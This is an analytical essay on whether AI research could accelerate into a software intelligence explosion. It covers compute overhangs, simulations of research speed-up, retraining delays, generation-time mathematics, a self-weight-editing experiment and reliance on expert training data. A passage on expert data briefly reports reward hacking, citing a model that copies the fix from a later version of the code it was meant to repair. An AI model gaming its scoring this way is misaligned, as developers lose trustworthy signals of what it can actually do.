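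The second meaning matters more for the start of a software intelligence explosion. Training a model takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the model can run a great many copies when training ends. Forethought describes a human-level AI system trained with $10^{29}$ operations over 100 days, or about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations a second. Davidson and Houlden assume that running the equivalent of one human researcher takes $10^{15}$ operations a second, so the same chips could run about 12 million of them. That assumption relies on an estimate of the brain's computation and supposes that the AI system would match it, so a real model may need far more or far less.

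Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers a company could run, based on how many tokens existing models use. OpenAI alone can generate roughly $10^{13}$ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of $5 \times 10^5$ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, about one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Current agents may use many more tokens than the models in that test, but even at a hundred times as many per working day, there would be 200,000 AI researchers, while leading companies employ only thousands of human ones. The calculation assumes an expert-level model would need about as much compute to run as today's models. If the first such model has to think for very long periods to reach expert level, the initial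 workforce could be much smaller.

One objection is that there is no overhang of idle chips, because companies are already short of them. OpenAI's $10^{13}$ tokens a day is the full capacity of chips that also have to serve its customers, and when one training run ends, another is usually waiting to begin.

Proponents reply that a company can reassign chips when research becomes the most valuable use of them. In Forethought's scenario, the chips that trained the human-level system are then used to improve it, half to search for better algorithms and half to continue its training. A company would not have to stop serving customers entirely, because Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that a tenth of OpenAI's capacity would run 2 million AI researchers.

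Some reassignment is already under way. Willison (2026), a programmer's weblog, reproduces a chart of daily AI spending by the median OpenAI researcher, which rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Most of the increase came after late July, when Willison's best guess is that staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model made it worthwhile to use much more computation for research within weeks. However, the chart measures spending in dollars and does not show where the extra computation came from.

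The reply answers the objection about running copies, but it is weaker for experiments, which need the same chips. If two million AI researchers shared the experiment compute of two thousand humans, each would have a thousandth of what each human had. Reassigning chips also gives a company only a one-time gain. That gain can explain a sudden jump when AI takes over research, but further acceleration with a fixed number of chips has to come from better software.

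### How large and how fast the explosion might be

Davidson and Houlden model the initial jump and the later feedback in one simulation. The simulation begins when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster than a human. That is a 900-fold increase in research labour, while the number of chips stays fixed.

The increase in speed is much smaller. In the model, labour and experiment compute contribute equally to progress, so thinking 30 times faster speeds up software progress by a factor of $30^{0.5}$, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers in parallel multiplies that by only $30^{0.3}$, or 2.8, because they duplicate some of one another's work, which brings the total to about 15. Davidson and Houlden also surveyed five AI researchers, whose answers translated into speed-ups of 10 or 28 depending on how the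 interviewer put the question. They settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would have found many of the easy improvements before full automation.

This part of the model assumes that more thinking can partly make up for fewer experiments, however scarce experiments become. If AI researchers needed a fixed amount of computation for each discovery, adding more researchers would soon stop helping.

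The simulation uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for $r$, with a median of 1.2, so progress accelerates after the initial jump in about 60 per cent of cases. It also caps software improvement at between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the starting point, and lowers $r$ steadily to zero as software approaches the cap. At the median values, $r$ falls from 1.2 to 1 one sixth of the way to the cap, after a roughly 70-fold gain in training efficiency. Progress then begins to slow, but remains much faster than before automation.

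The ceiling is the least certain number. Up to 6 of the factors of ten come from the estimated gap between AI training and human learning. The rest come from guesses about how far software could surpass the brain by using better-chosen data, more study than a human lifetime allows, and learning rules that biology cannot use. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that these gains far exceed any in the historical record. The largest past gain they cite is a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a GPT-2-level model.

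They then ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. They measured the results in years of overall AI progress at the recent rate, and assumed that software had caused half of that progress and additional chips the other half. With the number of chips fixed, three years of overall progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. The table's third column gives the chance that the initial jump alone would be large enough if progress neither accelerated nor slowed afterwards. This chance follows from their range of 2 to 32.

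| Overall AI progress | Speed of software progress required | Chance that the initial jump reaches it | Chance in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years in one year | 6 times the recent rate | 60% | 57% |
| 10 years in one year | 20 times | 17% | 18% |
| 3 years in four months | 18 times | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years in four months | 60 times | 0% | 12% |

Over a full year, the initial jump alone would give almost the same chances as the whole simulation, because the feedback loop speeds up progress in some runs and lets it fade in others, and the effects roughly balance. Over four months, the loop matters a great deal. Ten years of progress in that time would require software to improve 60 times faster than it recently has. Even the largest initial jump in the range is smaller than that, so every run that makes ten years of progress in four months depends on further acceleration.

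A sceptic who thinks that $r$ is below 1 could still expect three years of progress in one year, provided that full automation brings an initial speed-up of about eightfold. If scarce compute for experiments limited that speed-up to twofold, even this result would be doubtful, unless $r$ were high enough to make up for the slow start.

It took about three years to get from GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get from there to o3, an early reasoning model. To illustrate six years of progress, Davidson and Houlden use an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He estimates that it would take a company from 30,000 expert-level AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed to 30 million much more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress over one year could easily be more than three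 times faster than it has been and might be more than ten times faster. They do not expect it to be thirty times faster unless AI research moves to a fundamentally different approach.

The simulation is cautious in holding chips constant, but less cautious in assuming that better software will keep improving capabilities as it has in the past and that people never pause the work to check what the AI systems are doing. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version that allows time for retraining and found almost the same results. In another version, AI's help increases gradually over five years, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 per cent. However, this version also starts with a higher $r$ and more room for improvement, so the increase does not show that a gradual start by itself makes such rapid progress more likely.

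They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact percentages. It is mainly useful for showing how large the gap is between the increase in research labour and the increase in speed, and how much the outcome depends on a few uncertain quantities.

### Before full automation

The models above begin with full automation, but the loop may become important earlier. Forethought now dates the start of a software intelligence explosion to what it calls AI-human parity, the point at which a company's AI systems alone would make roughly as much research progress as its human researchers would with no AI tools from after 2020. Forethought guesses that the two together might make progress about ten times as fast as the humans alone, because each is good at things the other does badly. Human judgement would still matter at that stage, so the delays sceptics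 describe would apply to part of the work.

Economists have also tried to define the threshold for an intelligence explosion without requiring full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which two METR researchers wrote with seven other economists, works through simple models of AI speeding up AI research (METR, 2026). It defines self-sustaining acceleration as the point where AI systems can keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labour, training computation or other outside inputs. This is a demanding test, because nearly all AI progress so far has happened while companies were hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Drawing on the paper, Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold but those from newer systems are probably approaching it.

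## How much retraining slows the loop

In a rough research note for Forethought in March 2025, Tom Davidson concluded that retraining would delay a software intelligence explosion but would not prevent one. Simple growth models assume that AI researchers benefit from each software improvement at once, but many improvements help only after a training run. Davidson was responding to the objection that the loop cannot accelerate if it has to wait three months at every turn. He estimated that retraining would make the explosion take about 20 per cent longer by one method and about three times as long by the other. The difference between the estimates depends mostly on how suddenly AI takes over the research.

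### Spending efficiency gains on shorter training

Davidson divides each turn of the loop into improving the software and retraining the AI system. For the pace of progress to double, both steps have to take half as long. More and better AI researchers speed up the software step. On his median estimates, which he calls very uncertain, software has to double about five times before these researchers work twice as fast.

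More efficient training methods can speed up the retraining step. When a method becomes twice as efficient, the developer can train a more capable model with the same amount of computation, or an equally capable model with half the computation in half the time. Davidson supposes that the developer uses five doublings of efficiency to make models more capable, which halves the length of the software step, and a sixth to halve the length of the training run. The pace of progress then doubles after every six doublings instead of every five.

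The effect on the total time follows from a geometric series. If the pace doubles after every $N$ software doublings, each doubling takes $2^{-1/N}$ times as long as the one before, and an endless series of them takes

$$\frac{1}{1-2^{-1/N}}$$

times as long as the first. For $N=5$ this is about 7.7, and for $N=6$ it is about 9.2, or 19 per cent more. The same 19 per cent applies to any level of capability on the way, provided that the first doubling takes equally long in both cases.

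| Software doublings per doubling of pace, without and with retraining | Total time without retraining (first doubling = 1) | Total time with retraining | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 71% |
| 2 and 3 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 42% |
| 5 and 6 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 19% |
| 10 and 11 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 10% |
| 17 and 18 | 25.0 | 26.5 | 6% |

Retraining slows the loop most in the scenarios where it would otherwise have accelerated fastest. The last row uses the 17 doublings that follow from Davidson and Houlden's allowance for AI researchers getting in one another's way. Progress in that case accelerates so gradually that one more doubling makes little difference.

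Davidson assumes that software improvement and training happen one after the other. In practice researchers keep improving software while a model trains, so he overstates the delay here. He may also understate it by assuming that developers can spread training over enough chips that halving the computation halves the time. Training is a long series of small adjustments to the weights, and each adjustment starts from the result of the one before. Many chips can share the work of one adjustment, but they can't start the next until it is finished. A method that halves the computation therefore halves the time only if it needs fewer adjustments or makes each one quicker. Davidson warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers can't spread training over enough chips.

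The training run also has to keep getting shorter as long as progress accelerates. After five doublings of the pace, a 100-day run would have to take about three days, and after ten doublings a little over two hours. A three-day run is imaginable, but a two-hour run for the world's most capable model is much less so. Software might reach the limit of possible improvement first. Five doublings of the pace take thirty software doublings, a billionfold gain, which is already within Davidson and Houlden's range for that limit. In their central case the acceleration ends much earlier, after a roughly 70-fold gain, and training time would have to halve only about once.

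### If automation comes suddenly

Davidson's other method uses two spreadsheet models that start just after a company finishes a 100-day training run for a system that can do all AI research. In these models, software efficiency initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times faster than it has recently.

In the version without retraining, all the chips from that run go to finding better algorithms, and each discovery takes effect immediately. In the version with retraining, half the chips go to that search while the other half continue to train the existing system with the latest methods. The continued training makes little difference at first, because the system already has 100 days of training behind it. Its total effective training computation rises from $10^{29}$ operations to $1.6 \times 10^{29}$ after 60 days, $2.5 \times 10^{29}$ after 100 days and $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ after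 200 days. The last figure is a 13-fold gain (Davidson writes 100-fold, which does not match his table). From then on the loop speeds up quickly.

The results below give the number of months until capability becomes infinite in the equations.

| Software doublings per doubling of pace | Without retraining | With retraining, 30-day initial run | With retraining, 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
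| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | – | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

A 100-day training run makes the explosion take about three times as long, and a 30-day run about twice as long. Davidson infers that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have become shorter before it starts or gains that need no new run turn out to be large. Every row of the table assumes faster acceleration than his median of five doublings, so his central case would take even longer.

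Some of the slowdown in the spreadsheet arises because research gets only half the chips in the version with retraining, which would slow it down even if training took no time. On the other hand, the spreadsheet lets each day of training add to the model the company already has. A company that had to start from scratch would get nothing from the new run until it was nearly complete. The researcher Ege Erdil has built a version with that stricter rule.

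The two methods disagree because they assume different lengths for training runs when AI takes over. In the theoretical analysis, automation is gradual, and the developer shortens its runs as progress speeds up. By the time software progress is ten times faster, a 100-day run has shrunk to 10 days, which uses up about 3.3 software doublings. In the spreadsheet, software progress becomes ten times faster overnight and the run still takes 100 days. The retraining objection is therefore strongest against a sudden explosion, because if AI abruptly replaced human researchers and made progress much faster, the company would probably still have training runs planned for the slower pace.

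### How long training runs take

Frontier training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI estimates, based on 38 models, that the training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, with a range of 1.3 to 1.5. It also finds that the training time of notable AI models of all kinds, excluding those adapted from an existing model, has grown by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010.

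Estimates of how long a training run now takes vary. Davidson treated three months as typical in early 2025, and Chan and colleagues gave a figure of three months or more in September 2026. Epoch's trend would put a frontier run at about seven months by late 2026, but this is an extrapolation, and many developers do not disclose how long their runs take.

Companies have thus used better methods and more chips to train larger models rather than to train equally good ones faster. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models is still growing fivefold a year. Training larger models was a reasonable choice while software improved at its usual speed, but companies would not necessarily keep making that choice during an intelligence explosion.

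Epoch's argument about the longest sensible run explains why they might stop. Suppose that a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A longer run does more computation, but it has to begin earlier, with older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate $g$, a run of length $L$ delivers effective computation proportional to

$$L e^{-gL},$$

which is greatest when $L = 1/g$. With software improving threefold a year and chips by a factor of 1.35 for the same price, $g$ is $\ln 3 + \ln 1.35$, or about 1.4 a year. The best length is then 8.6 months, and Epoch's uncertainty range runs from about 6 to 14 months. On current trends, frontier runs reach this length around May 2027.

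If software progress became ten times faster, $g$ would be about 11.3 a year, and the best length for a training run would fall to about one month. A developer would therefore have a strong reason to shorten its runs during an explosion, because a model that took nine months to train would be badly out of date by the time it was finished. Training also takes one month in Davidson's shorter case, in which retraining doubles the duration of the explosion. This makes a doubling more plausible than a tripling, unless the developer fails to anticipate automation.

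*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a forum post that tests Epoch's model, argues that two of the assumptions behind this calculation are false. Past runs have stayed within all but the shortest of the limits the model implies, but their lengths do not support its account of how developers decide when to stop. Developers may also be able to add better methods during a run. If so, they would have less reason to keep runs short, but long runs would also delay improvements less.

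Shorter runs also do less computation. On a fixed stock of chips, a ten-day run can do only a tenth as much as a 100-day run, so better methods have to make up the difference before the new model improves on the old one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accordingly list training compute as a possible bottleneck in its own right.

### Why models come out every two months

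Release dates give a very different impression from training times. Davidson could still write in early 2025 that frontier models came out one to two years apart. Epoch AI has since recorded the following intervals for the main model series of two companies:

| Series | Period | Days between successive releases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | August 2025 to July 2026 | 98, 28, 56, 28, 49, 77 | 56 days |
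| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 to Opus 5 | May 2025 to July 2026 | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57 | 71 days |

If pre-training takes three months or more, a company cannot start and finish a new run between one of these releases and the next. It must either overlap its runs or base several releases on the same pre-trained model. It probably does some of both, but we can't tell from the release dates alone.

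More frequent releases have not visibly accelerated progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen roughly linearly, by about 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. GPT-5.6 scored 11 points higher than GPT-5, which came out eleven months earlier. OpenAI seems to have been delivering progress in smaller, more frequent steps. Progress may still be accelerating on some other scale, since nobody knows how many points a given gain in research ability should be worth.

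The interval between releases is therefore a poor guide to generation time, which is what matters for the feedback loop. Generation time is the time from when a model starts helping with research until a model improved by that help can replace it. It can be longer than the interval between releases if the old version contributed little to the new one, or shorter because a company can use a new model internally well before selling it.

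### Why infinite growth needs ever-shorter generations

In August 2026 Ord put generation time at the centre of the mathematics of intelligence explosions. Equations such as $dA/dt = kA^2$ describe a system that improves continuously, with each tiny gain contributing immediately to the next. AI development moves in steps, and some of them take months. Ord therefore lets capability rise by an amount $\Delta A_n$ in the $n$th turn of the loop, which takes a time $T_n$. He proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite time if and only if

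$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}.$$

If the generation times add up to a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many generations fit into a finite period and take capability past every level. Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times have no finite total, only a limited number of generations can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability can never rise by more than that total.

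Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. Suppose that the $n$th generation takes $1/n$ of a year and multiplies capability by $2^A$. Capability then rises extremely fast, but it is finite at every date because the generation times, $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, add up without limit. Suppose instead that the $n$th generation takes $1/n^{1.01}$ of a year and adds only $1/n$ to capability. The times then add up to about 101 years, and capability becomes infinite by then even though each gain is smaller than the last.

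This result gives the retraining objection only limited support, because growth can still be faster than any exponential even if training runs have a minimum length. Ord's model gives doubly exponential growth when generations have a fixed length and gains are proportional to the square of capability. He regards this kind of growth as the normal outcome for a loop that runs in discrete steps.

An example shows how fast such a loop could be. Suppose that the first generation takes six months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time, so the series runs 6, 4.8, 3.84 months and so on. The total is

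$$\frac{6}{1-0.8} = 30 \text{ months}.$$

If capability grows without bound, it becomes infinite after 30 months. Now suppose that every generation takes at least one month. The first nine generations take about 26 months, and each later one takes a month. By month 30, the company has completed 13 generations, and capability does not become infinite at any date.

If each generation doubles software efficiency, the company's software is by then about 8,000 times as efficient as at the start. Each further year multiplies its efficiency by another 4,096, a gain that would take about seven and a half years at the recent pace of threefold a year. If software counts as half of overall AI progress, as Davidson and Houlden count it, each of these years would bring nearly four years of overall progress at the recent pace.

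The minimum generation time and the gain per generation determine the final speed. The table shows how many years of software progress, at the recent pace, each calendar year would bring.

| Minimum generation time | Each generation doubles efficiency | Fourfold gain per generation | 16-fold gain per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.3 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
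| 1 month | 7.6 years | 15 years | 30 years |

With a minimum of three months per generation and a twofold gain each time, AI software would improve only two and a half times as fast as it does now, which sceptics could fairly call an ordinary speedup. With a minimum of one month and a fourfold gain, even cautious people would call it an explosion. Larger gains are less likely with shorter generations, because researchers have less time to find improvements and fewer results to learn from. Diminishing returns would also reduce the gain per generation unless the AI researchers improved fast enough to compensate.

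### Ord's phases and his warning

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could bring generation times close to zero. An agent can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but improving pre-training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Quick loops such as rewriting scaffolding affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements if nothing else changes.

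He describes how an explosion might unfold if each generation improved capability by a constant proportion. While people do the research, growth is exponential at a human pace. As AI systems take over, the time between generations falls and the growth rate rises. Once that time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling, which might be a physical limit or a limit of neural networks or the available training data.

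In this account, retraining limits the speed of the fast phase but does not stop AI from reaching it. Ord also warns that a constant tenfold speedup would be dangerous even without a singularity, because safety research, discussion within companies and society's ability to respond might not speed up nearly as much. Larger jumps between models would also give people less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones.

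Ord illustrates how little can be learned from a short burst of growth with an intelligence measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, which eventually outgrows every exponential but never becomes infinite. He suggests that governments might require frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning with automatic scoring. These figures would be more informative than release dates because they would show directly whether companies are shortening the slow part of the loop, the main point on which Davidson's two estimates differ.

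### Improvements that need no full training run

Davidson's spreadsheets leave out everything that improves an AI system without retraining it. He mentions better prompts, better tool use, scaffolding, more efficient ways of running the model, and perhaps fine-tuning (a short additional round of training). He writes that if these gains are large, very fast progress might be possible without training from scratch. These methods differ a good deal in how much they could contribute.

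**Scaffolding** is the quickest to change. A better system for dividing work among agents, checking their results or keeping records can go into use the day someone writes it. But its value depends on the model using it, and a better record of experiments is of limited help to a model that cannot tell a promising experiment from a poor one. This is the reason to accept Ord's view that improvements in scaffolding alone would soon run out, though each more capable model may make new kinds of scaffolding worthwhile.

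More efficient inference, meaning less computation to run the same model, allows more AI researchers to run on the same chips. But Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that ten times as many researchers would only about double the pace of progress. More efficient inference also speeds up reinforcement learning, because much of that work is running the model on practice problems, so it can shorten the next round of post-training.

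**Further post-training** has the strongest record. In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a model that scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning on the same pre-trained base to make R1, a reasoning model that scores 139.7, and released it 25 days after V3. The best models without such reasoning were gaining about six points a year, so one round of post-training gained more than they did in a year. However, an updated R1 four months later gained only a little over two points. A new post-training method can bring a large jump without a new pre-training run, but repeating it may bring much less.

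The forum post *METR Time Horizons* similarly argues that progress depends less on computation than people had thought, because reinforcement learning raised capabilities in 2024 and 2025 while using a fraction of total training computation. Its author also guessed that progress would slow in 2026 and 2027, but Epoch's dashboard showed no slowdown in November 2026, when the index was still rising by 14 points a year.

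Models can also **learn within their context**, the text available to them while they work. An agent that has read the results of fifty failed experiments can avoid repeating them, and a company can give the same record to every agent it runs. This may help research a lot, because much of what a human researcher learns in a month would fit into a long document. But the model has to read the record again each time, and some skills are hard to write down. Describing good research judgement to a model is unlikely to have the same effect as training it on thousands of examples.

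All of these gains would make an explosion faster than in Davidson's spreadsheets, particularly in the first months, before a new training run could finish. They would also affect later runs. For example, if agents with better scaffolding find twice as many improvements while one model trains, the next model starts from better methods. But none of these gains clearly replaces pre-training, which gives a model its broad knowledge and usually has to be redone from scratch for a new network design.

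### Continual learning

Continual learning means that a model keeps updating its weights as it works, so that what it learns lasts. A long-standing obstacle is that adjusting the weights for a new task can make the model forget what it learned before. 雷峰网's *强化学习大本营新作*, a September 2026 article in the Chinese technology press, describes FAME, a University of Alberta framework that addresses this problem in reinforcement learning.

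Other researchers let a model adapt during use. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) of New York University's Center for Data Science describes a world model (a system that predicts the results of possible actions) that adapts while it plans. A robot that uses it can respond when an object weighs less than expected or the lighting changes. This kind of learning after training is useful, but it is far from what a model would need to become a better AI researcher.

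An experiment from November 2026 comes closer to literal self-improvement. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its graded answers on practice math problems. The model could write code to change the weights and run itself up to 20 times to test the changes. The software blocked all ordinary training methods, so the model had to work out each edit by reasoning about what had gone wrong.

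The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. The session took a few hours on a single chip, and the edited model needs no extra computation per answer. In another test, the researchers overwrote part of a copy of the model with random noise, leaving it able to solve almost nothing. The undamaged model found the fault and repaired it well enough to recover 83 per cent of the original accuracy on image tasks, although it had used only text problems to find the repair.

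Fan and colleagues regard this as a necessary step towards recursive self-improvement. Cutting the time between model generations from several months to a few hours would be a drastic change. But the gain came mainly from helping the model finish answers that had previously run out of space, rather than from teaching it new mathematics. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached its limit.

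The sessions did not form an accelerating loop either. The model withdrew all its edits in five of the first eight sessions. Each session started from the original weights, so later sessions did not build on earlier ones. Smaller models from the same family did worse. The smallest made no edit, and one with 9 billion weights reduced its own accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. This gives some reason to expect more from larger models, but nobody has shown that a model can use such edits to become better at making further edits.

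Reliable continual learning would remove the wait for a training run to finish, but the system would still need computation to absorb what it learned, and that computation would compete with research for the same chips. The retraining version of Davidson's spreadsheet already assumes that a company can keep training the same system without starting again, and the explosion still takes about three times as long after a 100-day run. To remove most of the delay, a model would also have to learn far more from each example than current training methods allow.

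Faster learning would shift some of the delay to testing, which Lambert saw as a difficulty for models that change continually. Companies could automate many of the tests, but they would then be trusting AI systems to approve their own successors. If companies insist on human review, or if governments impose a waiting period between models, as some people have proposed, no training method can make the time between generations shorter than the review or waiting period.

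## Whether progress depends on training data from human experts

Even a company that could train a model in a day would still need training data. Early language models learned mostly from internet text, but companies have already used most of the good text, and little of it shows professionals doing their jobs. Companies now pay experts to produce the missing data. This dependence on experts seems more likely to delay full automation than to stop AI research from accelerating afterwards, though the argument for this is partly guesswork.

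### What experts supply

Experts provide training material in several forms. A worked demonstration records how someone does a task step by step so that a model can imitate it. Forethought mentions reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose. A grading rubric lists what a good answer must contain, so a program or another model can score thousands of attempts. For reinforcement learning environments, experts supply the tasks and rubrics and help make the simulated files realistic. Companies also filter out the weakest of the material they already have before training.

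Crowds of low-skilled annotators used to do most of this work, often by picking the better of two answers. Suppliers now hire lawyers, doctors, bankers and engineers, and have grown very quickly. One supplier, Mercor, has more than five million experts in its network and raised $750 million in November 2026 at a $20 billion valuation, according to its chief executive, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. Sacra's profile *Mercor* estimates that the company's annualized revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion ten months later. In a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody gave a total of 2.5 million expert hours for the second quarter. About 5,000 people working full time could do that many hours, so most of the five million can't be doing much of the work.

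Handshake, a competitor, began as a job site for students. *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that Handshake's AI training business grew from nothing to about $1 billion in yearly revenue in little more than a year, and that 60 to 70 per cent of that revenue goes to the experts.

Estimates for the whole industry vary. invertedpassion puts it at $10 billion. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Data Factory*, a podcast interview with the head of the supplier Labelbox, gives a figure of over $1 billion a year for each Western frontier company. AI Engineer (2026) cites Sean Cai's estimate of $10–15 billion a year for each company, but what it includes is unclear. Mercor and Handshake together take in about $4 billion a year, which fits the two lower figures much better. Cai's estimate may include the chips that companies use to generate data themselves. Transformer reports guesses that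 generating this data takes around 20 per cent of their computation.

Demand for experts has therefore risen while models improved, which counts against the idea that better models need less human help. But Mercor's growth shows that companies can buy several times as much expert work within a year if they want it badly enough.

### From a lawyer's outline to a training run

Making a training environment starts with finding and interviewing someone who knows the job, and AI already conducts some of these interviews. Labelbox uses AI to conduct more than 2,000 interviews with experts a day, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Foody's talk for Sequoia Capital uses a legal example to describe the steps that follow.

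A lawyer from a large firm describes a scenario based on a real project and outlines the emails, messages and files that the case would contain, down to the file sizes. Language models help write this material, and software loads it into copies of Google's office programs. The lawyer then sets a question, such as the maximum liability of an oil-tanker company under a particular law, and writes the rubric. To test the rubric, Mercor has a model attempt the task ten times. Before training begins, AI checkers and human reviewers assess whether the scores match the quality of the answers.

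Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, on 1,800 such tasks, using about $500,000 worth of computation. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7 to 26.6 per cent. At $2,000 a task, Foody's example price, the tasks would cost $3.6 million, or seven times as much as the computation. Frontier companies use more computation on each task. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Mechanize, another supplier, assumes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, which comes to $480. It also assumes that the task is used five times, which brings the total to $2,400. A bad task would then waste more money on computation than it cost to buy.

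Foody says that people are hardest to replace in writing the tasks and rubrics. He says that if Anthropic's Fable wrote criteria for its own mistakes, it might get half of the criteria wrong, which is too unreliable for training. He makes exceptions for mathematics, some coding, and computer security, where an attacking agent and a defending agent can test each other. A weaker model can also learn from tasks that a stronger one has written.

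Foody sells expert labour, so he has a reason to call it essential, but people on both sides of the market describe similar problems. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment suppliers and AI companies and found that the interviewees' main worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. One researcher gave the example of a model that finds the solution in a later version of the code it is supposed to fix. One founder of an environment company said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, and a researcher at a newer AI company worried that contractors might just be using language models. Z Finance, a Chinese business publication, reported in November 2026 that on some subcontracted orders suppliers prepared the first 5 per cent carefully and padded out the rest. Buyers have begun to catch this by training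 models with and without each supplier's data and comparing the results. That test is expensive, but it needs no expert, and an AI system could use it to judge data it had made itself.

Tasks also wear out. Reinforcement learning compares a model's attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if every attempt gets the same score. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

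$$1-(1-q)^{64}.$$

This is 73 per cent when $q$ is 2 per cent, but only 6 per cent when $q$ is 0.1 per cent. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, and one suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time. A model that improves ten times faster will pass through this range roughly ten times faster, and its developer will need new tasks roughly ten times as often. Human experts could hardly supply them that quickly, so in an intelligence explosion AI systems would have to make most of the tasks themselves.

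### Why missing data might hold AI back

Transformer set out the sceptics' case in July 2026. The case starts from sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gets out of each example. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more practice. Because models learn less from each example than people do, a short apprenticeship in each job is not enough, and companies have to manufacture examples in bulk.

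Training a model in one field may also do little to improve it in another. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) cites Mechanize's description of its own work, in which an engineer spends a week building an environment to fix one failure observed in a frontier model. He argues that if skills transferred well, companies would not need to buy them one at a time. The founder of an environment company likewise told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but do less to improve other abilities. Foody, however, says that training on Mercor's 1,800 tasks also improved GLM's results on tests of professional work that had no simulated files. Those are fairly similar kinds of office work, so the result does not show that training on the tasks would make a model any better at research.

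Reed argues more fundamentally that for most work the data does not exist, so learning more from each example would not help. Programmers left an enormous record of their actual work online, whereas people in most other professions left descriptions and advice. He compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* roughly indicates how much is missing. In its collection of 29 benchmarks, only 208 of 923 American occupations have a task with at least five test questions. These benchmarks are tests rather than training data, and companies may hold private training data for many more occupations.

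Automating AI research may also require data from human experts, even though much of the work is programming. Reed, a former researcher at the policy organisation GovAI, told Transformer that the work also includes designing experiments, running enormous computing clusters and coordinating many projects, and that much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Companies could record their staff at work, but he expects that they would need months of recordings to begin and that the first attempt would fail. He thinks such delays could make an intelligence explosion take several years longer. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments, adds that there are only so many top experts to hire in a field such as testing models for security weaknesses, and warns that going too fast will "just produce slop".

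Simulation may not solve the problem, because a model has to understand a messy workplace to simulate it well, and sceptics say a model can't understand one without the missing data. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI could master the whole economy from inside a data centre. It is a weaker objection to an explosion in AI research, because that research happens in data centres, where new training methods can be tested. For most of the essay, Reed assumes that AI research will be automated and disputes how quickly other abilities would follow.

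### How data shortages could slow each step

Tom Davidson answered arguments of this kind in a September 2026 analysis for Forethought. He says he looked hard for a data shortage that would stop a software intelligence explosion from accelerating and did not find one. A company may lack enough data of a kind it already has (quantity), data that shows the same skills at a higher standard (quality), or data on skills that its existing material does not show (coverage).

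He is least worried about the quantity of data, because part of software progress is reaching the same capability with less of it, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments.

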